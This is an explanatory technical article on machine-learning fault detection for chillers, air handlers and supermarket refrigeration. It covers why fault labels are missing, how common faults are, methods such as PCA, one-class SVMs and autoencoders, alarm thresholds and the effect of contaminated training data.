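# Reliability of machine-learning fault detection in building and industrial cooling

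## Cooling plant, faults and missing labels

Fault detection and diagnosis (FDD) for cooling equipment uses a plant's own measurements to detect when something is not working as intended, then identify the fault and its location. The equipment includes the chillers and air handlers that cool commercial buildings, and the refrigeration plants for supermarket cabinets and cold stores. Engineers have long relied on written rules and fixed alarm limits. Many newer systems use machine-learning models that learn from historical data how the plant's readings normally move together, and raise an alarm when new readings depart from that pattern.

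Such a model needs no examples of past faults, which is much of its appeal, since most plants have hardly any on record. The same shortage makes the model hard to test. To score an alarm system, an engineer needs periods when the equipment's condition is known, such as a week when the condenser was dirty and another when it was clean, and few plants have such records.

### How the equipment works and what it records

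Most cooling equipment uses a vapour-compression circuit, a closed loop of refrigerant with four main parts. The compressor turns cool, low-pressure refrigerant vapour into hot, high-pressure vapour. In the condenser, the vapour releases heat to outside air or water and becomes liquid. The liquid passes through an expansion valve, where its pressure drops abruptly and part of it flashes into vapour, leaving a mixture colder than the space or fluid that needs cooling. In the evaporator, the liquid in this mixture absorbs heat and boils, and the vapour returns to the compressor.

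Technicians judge the condition of the circuit partly from two temperature differences. Superheat is how many degrees warmer the vapour leaving the evaporator is than its boiling point at that pressure. Some superheat is desirable because liquid refrigerant can damage the compressor. Subcooling is how many degrees colder the liquid leaving the condenser is than the temperature at which it condensed. High superheat with low subcooling often points to a shortage of refrigerant.

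A chiller uses a refrigerant circuit to cool water, which pumps send around a building. An air-handling unit (AHU) blows air across a coil carrying the chilled water and into the ducts. Its dampers mix outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, and on mild days an "economiser" sequence opens them wide to cool the building with outdoor air alone. Further along the ducts, air terminal units (ATUs) adjust the flow to each zone and often reheat the air. A rooftop unit combines an air handler and its own refrigerant circuit in one box.

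In supermarkets, the refrigerant itself usually evaporates in the display cases, without a water loop. According to *Advanced Refrigeration Technologies*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, most US food shops use a centralised plant, in which a group of compressors shares suction and discharge pipes that run through the whole store. A typical plant holds 3,000 to 4,000 pounds (roughly 1.4 to 1.8 tonnes) of refrigerant. Shops tend to have one plant for frozen food and one or two others for dairy, meat and drinks.

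An air handler's control system records air temperatures (outdoor, mixed, return and supply), duct pressure, airflow, setpoints, fan speeds and the commands it sends to valves and dampers. For chillers, *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents in industrial maintenance, provides fifteen-minute readings that include return-water temperature and efficiency, with the noise, gaps and seasonal swings of real operation. Data from refrigeration plants can be even messier. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (Holly, Heel and colleagues, 2022) describes plants with several hundred sensors, many of them added later. Their data combine temperatures, vibration and engine speed with on/off health signals and counters of how long a component has paused, and each signal arrives at its own irregular intervals.

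An entry showing a valve at 60% open usually records the controller's command, not the valve's measured position, so a stuck valve may be somewhere else entirely. Feedback control can also hide faults. If the heating valve in an air handler leaks and warms the air, the controller opens the cooling valve further until the supply air is back at its setpoint. The temperature then looks normal while the building wastes energy heating and cooling the same air, and the main trace of the fault is a cooling command somewhat higher than the weather warrants. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) makes the same point about biased temperature sensors, noting that a control loop can mask the signature of a fault or spread it over other signals.

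### Fault, failure and anomaly

A fault is a condition in which equipment or controls do not work as intended, though the plant may keep running. Refrigerant leaks are the standard example in supermarkets. According to the EPA, a centralised plant can lose more than 20% of its refrigerant charge in a year, yet the shop may stay open and keep its food cold throughout. A failure is the loss of a required function, as when a compressor stops or a cold store warms up. An anomaly is a set of readings that depart from the learned pattern, whether or not a fault caused them. For example, the hottest week since monitoring began may drive healthy compressors to loads outside the model's training data and trigger an alarm when there is no fault.

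Faults that produce no anomaly are more awkward. If a valve has leaked since installation, its readings are part of the pattern the model learned, so they are not anomalous. Writers do not always distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. Holly and colleagues, for instance, describe their method as identifying "system failures" when the model's error passes a threshold. Crossing the threshold establishes only an anomaly, and other evidence is needed to show that a fault or failure caused it.

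Fault detection also establishes only that something is wrong. Localisation narrows the fault to certain sensors or a subsystem, such as the return-air section of an air handler, and diagnosis identifies the cause, such as a stuck damper or a sensor out of calibration. For example, an abnormally high supply-air temperature reading may mean that the air is too warm or that the sensor is wrong. If the air is too warm, the cause may be a chilled-water problem outside the air handler. According to *Active multi-mode data analysis to improve fault diagnosis in AHUs*, commercial FDD tools often return several candidate root causes for one fault, or none.

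### Counting right and wrong alarms

Four measures of a detector's performance all come from one table of counts. In this invented example, we know whether a chiller had a fault on each of 1,000 days.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| No alarm | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free days with an alarm: 49 out of 980, or 5%. Recall is the share of faulty days that the detector caught: 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms with a real fault behind them, which is 15 out of 64, or about 23%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

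F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and comes to about 0.36. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by sounding an alarm every day (perfect recall, dismal precision) or by sounding one only when the fault is glaring.

More than three out of four alarms in the table are false, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because faults are rare. With 980 healthy days and 20 faulty ones, false alarms outnumber correct ones. If faults were present on 400 of the 1,000 days, precision would be about 91% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A precision figure from one plant therefore means little at another unless faults are about equally common in both.

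Without labels, an operator knows only the right-hand column, which shows 64 alarms and 936 quiet days. Sending a technician to check every alarm would fill in the top row and give the precision. Recall would remain unknown because the five days with missed faults are among the 936 quiet ones, and nobody sends a technician to inspect a plant that has raised no alarm.

### Why the labels are missing

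Repair records are the obvious place to look for missing fault labels, but Holly and colleagues found that operators do not yet collect damage and outage reports systematically and consistently. Existing records are also hard to use. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) of IBM worked with data from 11 chillers whose work orders had no proper labels, only free text that was full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. They used a language model and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then assigned codes to the old orders. Coding alone does not solve another difficulty they name, which is linking an alert or anomaly to the repair that followed it.

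Language models can tidy a technician's notes but cannot supply missing information. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) applied a language model to 16,316 maintenance records. Of these, 21% still lacked enough information to name a failure mode, and 19% lacked enough to tell what action the crew had taken. Common defects were alarm notices with no identifiable repair, generic instructions and truncated text. These records come from wind turbines rather than cooling plant, but nothing suggests that plant-room notes are more complete.

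The automation system's logs hold long series of temperatures, pressures and commands, but they do not record whether the equipment was healthy, faulty or merely in an unusual state at the time. FDD software keeps a history of its alarms, but that history generally does not record whether anyone investigated them or what they found. Investigating costs money, and a building team with a long list of alarms tends to spend it on that day's complaints.

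Some researchers think the shortage of labels is overstated. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that nobody needs to search millions of readings by hand, because companies already record incidents, repairs and part replacements routinely, and an engineer can identify fault periods from those records with almost no extra effort. This yields few cases (12 failure episodes in one server dataset and 21 in one from a water-treatment plant), but a handful of confirmed cases is far better than none for testing a detector.

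The argument is fair for failures but weaker for faults that nobody reports. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, did what it recommends for 93 substations, the units that pass heat from a city's network into a building. Service records contained an average of 1.5 incident reports per substation per year. Nearly all of these began with a customer noticing a loss of comfort, and the researchers warn that faults affecting only efficiency may have no label, since customers may not notice them. The same problem exists in cooling, where an air handler that heats and cools the same air may go unreported, while a cold store that gets too warm leaves a record. Most of the few public labelled datasets for cooling equipment get around this by creating faults on purpose, in test buildings or in simulation.

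### How common are faults?

The missing labels matter partly because faults are more common than breakdowns, so an engineer cannot safely assume that a period without a breakdown was fault-free. The largest body of evidence for this comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, collected reports of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) faults from six providers of FDD software and one large building owner. The data covered over 60,000 pieces of equipment: 3,660 air handlers, 53,865 air terminal units and 7,974 rooftop units. The published results leave out the rooftop units, whose analysis was unfinished. The reports spanned at least a year for nine in ten buildings.

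Each provider had its own vocabulary, in one case with 1,105 different fault names, so the researchers mapped 1,563 names by hand onto 182 standard ones. They then reduced every report to a yes or no per day. A given fault on a given machine on a given date counts once, whether the symptoms lasted one hour or twenty-four. An earlier paper on the same project, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows of Commercial Buildings' HVAC Fault Data*, gives the size of the result: almost 18 million of these "fault-days". From them the team computed, for each fault on each machine,

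percent time faulted = 100 × days with a report of that fault ÷ days under monitoring.

A fault that the software reported on 183 of 366 days scores 50%.

On an average day, 40% of air handlers and 30% of air terminal units had at least one reported fault. In a month, an air handler had about three different faults and a terminal unit about one, for an average total of 245 per building. The most common fault, a supply-air temperature that did not match its setpoint, appeared at least once on 55% of air handlers. On equipment with supply-air humidity faults, the software reported them on an average of 43% of days. The worst 34% of air handlers accounted for 80% of all air-handler fault-days, and some machines had no reported faults.

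These figures count faults reported by FDD software, which nobody confirmed individually. Crowe and colleagues state that they could not quantify false positives and that the software products probably differ in how readily they report a fault. Because the daily count records only whether a machine had any reported fault, the headline number is sensitive to small error rates. On average, 26 of the study's fault types applied to an air handler. If the software checked for each of them, and each check independently gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred, about 23% of healthy air handlers would show a "fault" on any given day. The real error rates are unknown, and errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the calculation shows that when 40% of machines have a reported fault, the share with a real fault could be well below 40%.

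In *Field measurement-based validation of fault diagnostics for commercial building HVAC systems*, Ebrahimifakhar, Chen and colleagues inspected two shops with a total of 49 rooftop units, all monitored by one FDD tool. They found that the tool had reported faults that did not exist, missed real ones, and not looked for some kinds of fault that were present. In one building it listed all 27 carbon-dioxide sensors as faulty, but the inspectors found that the building had no such sensors. Two shops are too few to show how often these errors occur. Crowe and colleagues say that preliminary results from the project's wider field checks broadly supported using the reports to estimate how common faults are. They also suggest that missed faults are unlikely to be a major practical problem, given how many faults are reported. That does not follow, since a tool can report many faults and still miss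 those it has no rule for.

The study's sample was also not representative of US buildings. Owners who pay for FDD software may run better buildings than most, in which case faults would be more common elsewhere. The study left out chillers, pumps and cooling towers, so its percentages do not apply directly to a chiller plant or a supermarket. Li and Braun also found faults to be common in a different type of equipment. Their 2004 paper, *Application of Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostics For Rooftop Air Conditioners*, reported that faults affected about 70% of the systems they investigated in California and that about 40% had more than one, though they too relied on an automated method. NIST, the US standards institute, says HVAC equipment routinely performs worse than designed, often unnoticed for long periods.

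Faults are far more common than failures. Even if half of the air-handler days with a fault report had no real fault, one air-handler day in five would still have one. Equipment can therefore have faults without breaking down, and data that engineers label normal because nobody complained probably contain some. This contamination, as it is called, can raise the threshold at which a detector sounds an alarm, and the most persistent faults are the most likely to be learned as normal.

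Faulty periods are hard to remove from historical data. An engineer can cut out the weeks around each recorded repair, but this misses faults that nobody found and may remove too much data from one season. For one of the chillers that Zhou and Patel studied, routine maintenance in 2017 was spread fairly evenly over the year, while corrective repairs clustered in summer. Cutting out the weeks around those repairs would remove much of the hot-weather data most needed to train the model.

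## How a detector learns normal operation and raises an alarm

A detector trained on data from normal operation turns each set of readings into a single number, the score, which should be low when the plant runs as it did in the training data and high when it does not. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can choose the scoring method and the threshold separately, and a poor choice of either can make the detector useless.

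"Normal" here only means "like the training data". In *A review of data-driven fault detection and diagnostics for building HVAC systems*, Chen, O'Neill and colleagues (2023) call this reference state the baseline and define it as operation that people consider satisfactory, such as a building's operation just after commissioning. They think a real building can hardly ever be truly fault-free, so a realistic detector looks for significant departures from the baseline. They also warn that the baseline has to match the operating mode, because an air handler uses different components for heating and cooling, and a change in the weather can switch it between modes without any fault.

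### Predicting each reading from the others

A detector can score a reading by predicting its value and calculating the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. A regression model might predict the supply-air temperature from the outdoor temperature, valve commands and fan speeds. A forecasting model predicts it from earlier readings, often including earlier values of the same temperature.

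Dietz, Scholzen and colleagues, in *An easy to set up residual generator based on multilayer perceptron networks*, built a regression detector for twelve air handlers, six in a university building in Luxembourg and six in a German school. They trained a separate small neural network for each variable and control signal, using two hours of data from all the others as its input. After scaling every variable to a range of 0 to 1, they combined the residuals into one score, the length of the residual vector:

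‖r‖ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).

The detector reports a fault when this score exceeds twice its standard deviation in fault-free operation.

The method assumes that the training data cover every normal mode and that the relationships between variables stay the same. In the university building, the training data for one air handler included little adiabatic cooling, a mode that cools the extracted air by evaporating water into it. On an August day in this mode, the predicted supply-air temperature was off by as much as 2.4 °C, an error that could easily be mistaken for a fault. On an autumn day in modes better represented in the training data, the error was at most 0.8 °C. In the school, the relationships between variables changed because someone had adjusted the settings of the radiators and the central heating, which lie outside the air handlers. As a result, predictions of the exhaust-air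 and return-water temperatures became less accurate.

Regression has an important advantage in cooling because it can take the weather into account when judging a reading. Müller (2025), in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, distinguishes readings that are unusual in themselves from readings that are unusual given everything else known at the time. In a heatwave, high compressor power is unusual in itself but expected given the outdoor temperature. Müller, who works at Microsoft and draws on its cloud systems, argues that operators mostly want to know about the second kind, while research concentrates on detecting unusual combinations of all the variables together. A regression model with outdoor temperature among its inputs can directly detect readings that are unusual for the weather, provided it can extrapolate to weather hotter than any in its training data.

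### Principal components and the one-class support vector machine

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which a plant's readings vary most. If two temperatures always rise and fall together, a single direction describes both. An engineer keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation in the normal data, projects each new set of readings x onto them, and measures what is left over:

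score = ‖x − PPᵀx‖²,

where the columns of the matrix P are the directions kept. Suppose two sensors, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, normally show equal values. On a hot day both might read 2, which lies exactly on the learned direction and scores 0. If one reads 1 and the other −1, each value is ordinary by itself, but the pair scores 2 because the usual relationship has broken down. PCA assumes that these relationships are linear and that one set of directions serves all operating modes, so a plant with very different modes may need a separate model for each.

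A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. It uses a measure of similarity between points, commonly

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. A new point falls inside the boundary if it is similar enough to the training points that define it, and its signed distance from the boundary serves as the score. The width σ controls how closely the boundary follows the data. If σ is too small, the boundary hugs individual training points and normal readings fall outside. If it is too large, the boundary encloses empty regions where faults could go unnoticed. A second setting, ν, is an upper limit on the share of training points that may lie outside, so this method comes with a threshold built in.

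Beghi, Cecchinato and colleagues, in *A One-Class SVM Based Tool for Machine Learning Novelty Detection*, combined the two methods on data from a 316-kilowatt laboratory chiller in which earlier researchers had deliberately introduced faults. They set ν to 0.05 and described the chiller by fifteen quantities, such as superheat, subcooling and compressor power. Most of the variation in these came from ordinary changes in load and water temperature, which hid the smaller changes that faults caused. They therefore discarded the seven largest components, which PCA users normally keep, and trained the SVM on the remaining eight. This at least halved the average error rate compared with using all fifteen.

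The result makes physical sense because the largest components mostly describe how hard the chiller is working. But the researchers decided how many components to drop by comparing error rates on data that included known faults. A plant without labelled faults could not choose the number this way, and seven may be wrong for another chiller. The researchers also removed readings taken while conditions were changing, which left about 60% of the data. The boundary therefore describes steady running but not normal start-ups.

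### An autoencoder for a refrigeration plant

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal readings well and faulty ones badly. PCA works similarly but captures only linear relationships, while an autoencoder can also learn curved ones, such as the way compressor power rises with load.

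Holly and colleagues made several decisions about their data before training an autoencoder for an industrial refrigeration plant. They first removed early periods that lacked sensors the plant's experts considered important, and dropped signals that correlated highly with others. Dropping correlated signals makes the model smaller, but it can also remove useful evidence, because a sudden disagreement between two sensors that normally agree is a good sign that one has failed. They also added three time signals (month, hour and weekday) to the 34 sensor signals.

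The sensors recorded at irregular intervals, so their data was then resampled to one value per 60 seconds. This value was the average over the minute for ordinary measurements such as temperatures, the maximum for on/off health signals, and the minimum for counters. A single "on" therefore marks the whole minute. If a sensor sent nothing, its last value was carried forward, so a silent sensor looks the same as one measuring a constant temperature. Müller calls resampling a neglected problem, partly because it can smooth away real anomalies or create new ones.

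The researchers then cut the data into ten-minute windows. Each window contains 10 × 37 = 370 numbers, which they scale to between 0 and 1 using the range in the training data. A 54-day test period yields 7,776 windows, and the detector produces one score for each, or one every ten minutes.

The network compresses the 370 inputs through layers of 370 and 185 units, then expands them through layers of 185 and 370 units to produce 370 outputs. It uses long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which can carry information from one time step to the next. But this design feeds in the whole window as a single step, so there are no separate steps within a window for the layers to carry information between. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data and stopped early if progress stalled.

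The total reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the inputs and the outputs:

RE_total = (1/wn) × Σ (Fⱼ − F′ⱼ)², summed over j = 1, …, wn.

Here w is the window length (10), n is the number of signals (37), Fⱼ is a scaled reading and F′ⱼ is the network's reconstruction of it. Holly and colleagues also calculate an error for each sensor to trace the source of an alarm.

Averaging over all signals makes the score stable but dilutes the effect of a fault in only one of them. Suppose the network reconstructs 36 signals perfectly but is off by half the range on one more for the full ten minutes. The score is 10 × 0.5² ÷ 370, or about 0.007. It would be the same if all 37 signals were off by about 8% of their range, so a badly wrong reading from one sensor can look the same as small, harmless errors across all of them.

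How far to compress the data is another open choice. Readings a minute apart are often nearly identical, so 185 numbers may be more than enough to describe ten minutes of 37 signals, whether the plant is healthy or faulty. A network that keeps that many numbers could learn to copy its input, and would then reconstruct faults too. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of simulated turbofan engines, first uses a regression to remove the effects of changing operating conditions, then compresses the data to four numbers. This two-stage approach might also suit chillers, where load and weather cause most of the variation.

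All these methods need training data that represent the full range of normal operation. *TARD* (2025), a paper on fault detection under changing conditions, points out that newly installed systems rarely have such data. Adding the time of year as an input can make the shortage worse. Roelofs and colleagues added the day of the year as an input to one version of their autoencoder for heating substations, and that version detected more faults and detected them earlier. But some substations had less than a year of training data, and the researchers suspect that the model was partly reacting to seasons missing from that data. In one case, its alarm count kept rising after a technician had fixed the fault.

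### Pretrained models and other recent methods

Collecting a year of data for every plant is slow, so researchers have begun to test time-series foundation models. These are large forecasting models, trained on data from many fields, that can be applied to a new plant without further training. So far, the results give little reason to replace simpler models.

The test closest to cooling is in Wen and Chen's *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026), which used hourly data from twelve electricity meters in buildings. The data had no fault labels, so Wen and Chen inserted artificial disturbances such as spikes, slow drifts and stuck values. Two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, forecast each hour from the previous 48, while conventional models trained on each meter's own history. TimesFM made the smallest forecasting errors, but it detected disturbances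 only slightly better than LightGBM, a conventional decision-tree model, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed reading scores higher than an undisturbed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) LightGBM was slightly ahead on a measure that gives more weight to precision. No model did well on stuck values or delayed responses, which resemble common faults in valves and sensors.

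With a threshold that flagged 5% of its training scores, LightGBM detected 36% of the disturbed readings. But only about 7% of its alarms were correct, partly because disturbances made up about 1% of the data.

Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applied TimesFM to a water-treatment plant with 51 signals, forecasting each signal from its own last 100 readings. The forecasting error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once all 100 readings came from the anomalous period, the model correctly forecast that the anomalous pattern would continue. The F1 score was close to zero, even though the researchers used the test labels to pick the best possible threshold. Using the model's internal representations as input to a separate anomaly detector raised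 F1 to 0.48, while plain PCA reconstruction error scored 0.83.

PCA did better because it compares every reading with one fixed description of normal operation, which does not shift when a fault persists. This matters in cooling plant, where a fouled condenser or a leaking valve can go on for months. Any forecasting model that relies on recent values of the same sensor runs a similar risk of adapting to the fault. The regression models of Dietz and colleagues avoid part of this risk because they estimate each variable without using its own past values. Uray and colleagues tested one pretrained model on one plant, and they note that strong results have been reported for ChronosAD, which uses the representations of a different pretrained model. Further training on the plant's own data might also help. For now, their findings suggest using pretrained models to find when a plant's behaviour changed.

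Other recent work on cooling tends to need labelled faults at some point, even when the main model does not. Mulumba and Sousa (2025), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Buildings*, feed the output of a forecasting model for chillers into a support vector machine. They tune how quickly the forecasting model forgets old data using the F1 score, which requires known faults. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) uses one language model to write detection rules as code, each with a physical explanation, and another to compare better and worse rules and suggest improvements. Engineers can read and check these rules, which is an advantage over a neural network, but the system needs cases where the answer is known to tell which rules perform better.

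### Setting the threshold

Holly and colleagues use the threshold

T = μ + cσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the total reconstruction error on the training data. They chose the constant c from ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. To draw these curves they used proxy labels, which they generated mainly from expert limits on each sensor. The autoencoder itself needed no labels, but its threshold did.

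Without labels, engineers often simply set c to 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), only 0.135% of fault-free scores exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations. For scores with an arbitrary distribution, the best available guarantee is Cantelli's inequality:

P(score ≥ μ + cσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + c²).

With c = 3 this gives at most 10%, about 74 times the figure for the bell curve. A score that is μ − σ/3 for 90% of the time and μ + 3σ for the other 10% reaches this limit exactly. A plant that spends a tenth of its time in a normal mode that the model reconstructs badly could come fairly close.

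Most plants will fall between these figures. Reconstruction errors are squared, so large values are more common than the bell curve predicts. The square of a single normally distributed residual, for example, exceeds its three-sigma threshold about 2.2% of the time. Averaging over many signals brings the distribution closer to the bell curve, but less so when the signals' errors are correlated, as they tend to be in a refrigerant circuit. A less accurate model also has more scattered scores, so the formula gives it a higher threshold and more faults go undetected, as Dietz and colleagues observe of their own threshold.

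An engineer can set the threshold at an empirical quantile, so that a chosen share of the scores from normal operation lies above it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Wen and Chen used the 95th percentile, Roelofs and colleagues the 99th, and Müller the 99.9th in an example with a laboratory freezer. The method does assume that future fault-free scores will be distributed like past ones, and that there are enough past scores to locate the quantile. A year of ten-minute scores contains 52,560 values, of which only 53 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a few hot afternoons could account for all of them.

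Scores from the training data also tend to be too low, because the model was fitted to those data. For the university air handlers that Dietz and colleagues studied, the average prediction error was 3% to 5% of each variable's range in training and 8% to 17% in a later test period. Part of the increase may reflect real faults or changes in operation, but a threshold set at a quantile of the training scores would have produced many more alarms than intended. Calculating the threshold from normal data not used in training is safer.

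For very low false-alarm rates, there may be too few high scores to read off a quantile. Extreme-value fitting estimates the tail of the distribution instead. The engineer picks a fairly high level u and fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which scores exceed it. If a share pᵤ of normal scores exceeds u, the threshold for a smaller target rate q is

T = u + (β/ξ) × [(pᵤ/q)^ξ − 1],

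where β describes the scale of the excesses and ξ how heavy the tail is. This assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data, and standard fitting methods also assume that the excesses are independent. Small differences in ξ matter a great deal. Say 2% of scores exceed u = 1.5, β is 0.1 and the target rate is 0.01%. As ξ approaches 0, the threshold approaches 2.03. With ξ = 0.3 it is 2.80. A few dozen independent excesses will often not be enough to tell these two cases apart.

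Conformal p-values offer a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The engineer sets aside m scores from normal operation, and for each new score s calculates

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores ≥ s) / (m + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen rate α. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, as long as the new score and the set-aside scores are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. Scores from a cooling plant are not exchangeable when the set-aside scores come from spring and the new ones from July.

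Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of set-aside scores. For α = 0.1%, an engineer needs at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the detector raises an alarm only when a new score is higher than all of them. In about one set in seven, the highest score would be low enough to make the false-alarm rate from then on more than twice the target.

Müller considers setting the threshold an unsolved problem in practice, and notes that researchers often avoid it by testing detectors at an ideal threshold that they could only find by knowing the right answers. Even a well-set statistical threshold does not guarantee useful alarms. In Müller's freezer example, the detector flagged a brief dip in temperature after a power cut, which probably did not matter to the operator, as well as a rise of several degrees caused by someone leaving the door open.

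### From flagged minutes to alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per minute, a healthy unit would have an average of 1.44 flagged minutes in a 1,440-minute day, and an operator with 200 healthy units would have 288. If these minutes occurred independently, nearly all of them would be isolated, and the operator would face close to 288 separate alarms every day.

In practice, false alarms cluster. Temperatures change slowly, and an unusual but harmless condition, such as a long start-up or a very humid afternoon, raises the score for as long as it lasts. Overlapping windows add to the effect. If a ten-minute window moves forward one minute at a time, one odd reading appears in ten consecutive windows. A real fault can also cause false alarms after it ends. Dietz and colleagues simulated a heat-recovery failure that lasted from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Their detector caught it, but raised further alarms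 when the system started the next day, because the room had not yet recovered.

An episode is an unbroken run of flagged minutes. If episodes last 20 minutes on average, 288 flagged minutes a day across the 200 units make about 14 episodes, or one per unit every two weeks. The operator's workload depends on the number of episodes, so estimating it from a per-minute false-alarm rate also requires their typical length. Episodes also cluster across units, since a heatwave can affect a whole region in one afternoon. Müller describes a grocery chain with thousands of cooling units, where a power cut might set off hundreds of alarms, and recommends sending one alert for the region.

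Many systems add a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after the score has stayed high for some time. If flagged minutes were independent, the chance that any given three consecutive minutes would all be flagged would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a rule requiring three in a row would produce about one false alarm in nine years across all 200 units. If flagged minutes come in 20-minute episodes, the same rule would remove very few false alarms. Persistence rules are good at suppressing brief spikes from noisy sensors or lost data, but do little about harmless conditions that last longer than the waiting time. They also delay every correct alarm and can miss faults that come and go.

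Roelofs and colleagues used a more forgiving version, in which a counter goes up by one for each anomalous reading, down by one for each normal reading, and stays the same during maintenance. A single normal reading during a fault therefore does not reset the count. The system raises an alarm when the counter reaches a threshold, which they set between 8 and 24. With readings every ten minutes, a fault had to last at least 80 minutes to trigger an alarm at the lowest threshold and four hours at the highest. That is acceptable for a slow loss of efficiency, but probably too long for a cold store whose door is open.

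### When the training data contain faults

The thresholds above all assume that the scores used to set them come from healthy equipment. Suppose that scores for healthy readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a certain fault raises the mean to 3 without changing the curve's shape or spread. A three-sigma threshold set from healthy readings alone is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and practically every faulty reading exceeds it.

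Now suppose that 10% of the supposedly normal data contain this fault. The overall mean rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The variance is the spread within each group plus the spread between them, 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (3 − 1)² = 0.40, so the standard deviation is about 0.63. The threshold becomes 1.2 + 3 × 0.63, or about 3.1, which is higher than the average faulty score, and only 31% of faulty readings exceed it.

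| Share of training data with the fault | Three-sigma threshold | Faulty readings detected | 99th-percentile threshold | Faulty readings detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | nearly 100% | 1.47 | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 2.54 | 99% | 3.17 | 20% |
| 10% | 3.10 | 31% | 3.26 | 10% |
| 20% | 3.87 | almost none | 3.33 | 5% |

The three-sigma rule works well when 5% of the training data are faulty, but becomes less reliable quickly as contamination rises further. The 99th percentile becomes less reliable at much lower contamination, because it flags exactly 1% of the training data. If 5% of the data are faulty and those readings have the highest scores, four-fifths of the faulty readings fall below the threshold and are missed.

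A detector that flags 31% of readings during a fault may still be enough to detect one that lasts for days. But 31% could be too few to trigger an alarm under a persistence rule. With a counter like that of Roelofs and colleagues, the count would fall about twice as often as it rose, and would practically never reach the alarm level.

Much of this problem can be fixed by replacing the mean and standard deviation in the threshold with the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. These two measures change little when a tenth of the data are faulty. Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The resulting threshold is about 1.7 at 10% contamination, and nearly every faulty reading exceeds it.

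This works only if faulty readings keep their high scores, as the example assumes. A real autoencoder or regression model trained on the faulty period may learn to reproduce the fault. The fault's average score would then fall from 3 towards 1, where no threshold can separate it from healthy operation. Large networks are especially prone to this because they can fit several patterns at once.

The remedy is to remove suspect periods from the data before training. When a customer had reported a fault, Roelofs and colleagues removed everything from the first visible sign of trouble until four hours after the repair. If they saw no sign in the data, they removed the 48 hours before the report. Faults that dated from commissioning, such as a badly placed outdoor temperature sensor, left no healthy period to train on, so the researchers recommend checks at installation instead.

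## What cross-validation on normal data can and cannot show

Without labelled faults, engineers usually test a detector by cross-validation. After removing suspect periods from a plant's history, they repeatedly train the detector on part of the remaining normal data and test it on the part held out. This can give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate if the held-out data resemble the conditions the detector will meet in use, but it cannot estimate how many faults the detector will miss.

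### What k-fold cross-validation measures

In k-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides the data into k equal parts, called folds. With five folds, the engineer trains a model on folds 2 to 5 and scores it on fold 1, then trains a new model on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores it on fold 2, and so on. By the end, every reading has a score from a model that did not train on it. Holly and colleagues used four folds for their refrigeration plant.

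When every fold is treated as normal, the held-out scores show the model's typical prediction or reconstruction error on new data. They also give a false-alarm rate if the engineer sets the threshold using only the training folds and counts how many held-out readings exceed it. If a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal readings flags 4% of the held-out ones, either the model has fitted its training data too closely or the held-out period was different from the rest. If the engineer instead sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the held-out scores, the rate will always be 1%, however poor the model is.

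Contamination distorts this estimate. If a share c of the "normal" data contains faults, the share of held-out readings flagged is

(1 − c) × false-alarm rate + c × recall.

Suppose 5% of the readings are faulty and two detectors both have a true false-alarm rate of 1%. The one with 20% recall flags about 2% of the readings, and the one with 80% recall flags about 5%. Since the engineer counts every flag as a false alarm, the better detector appears to have more than twice the false-alarm rate of the other.

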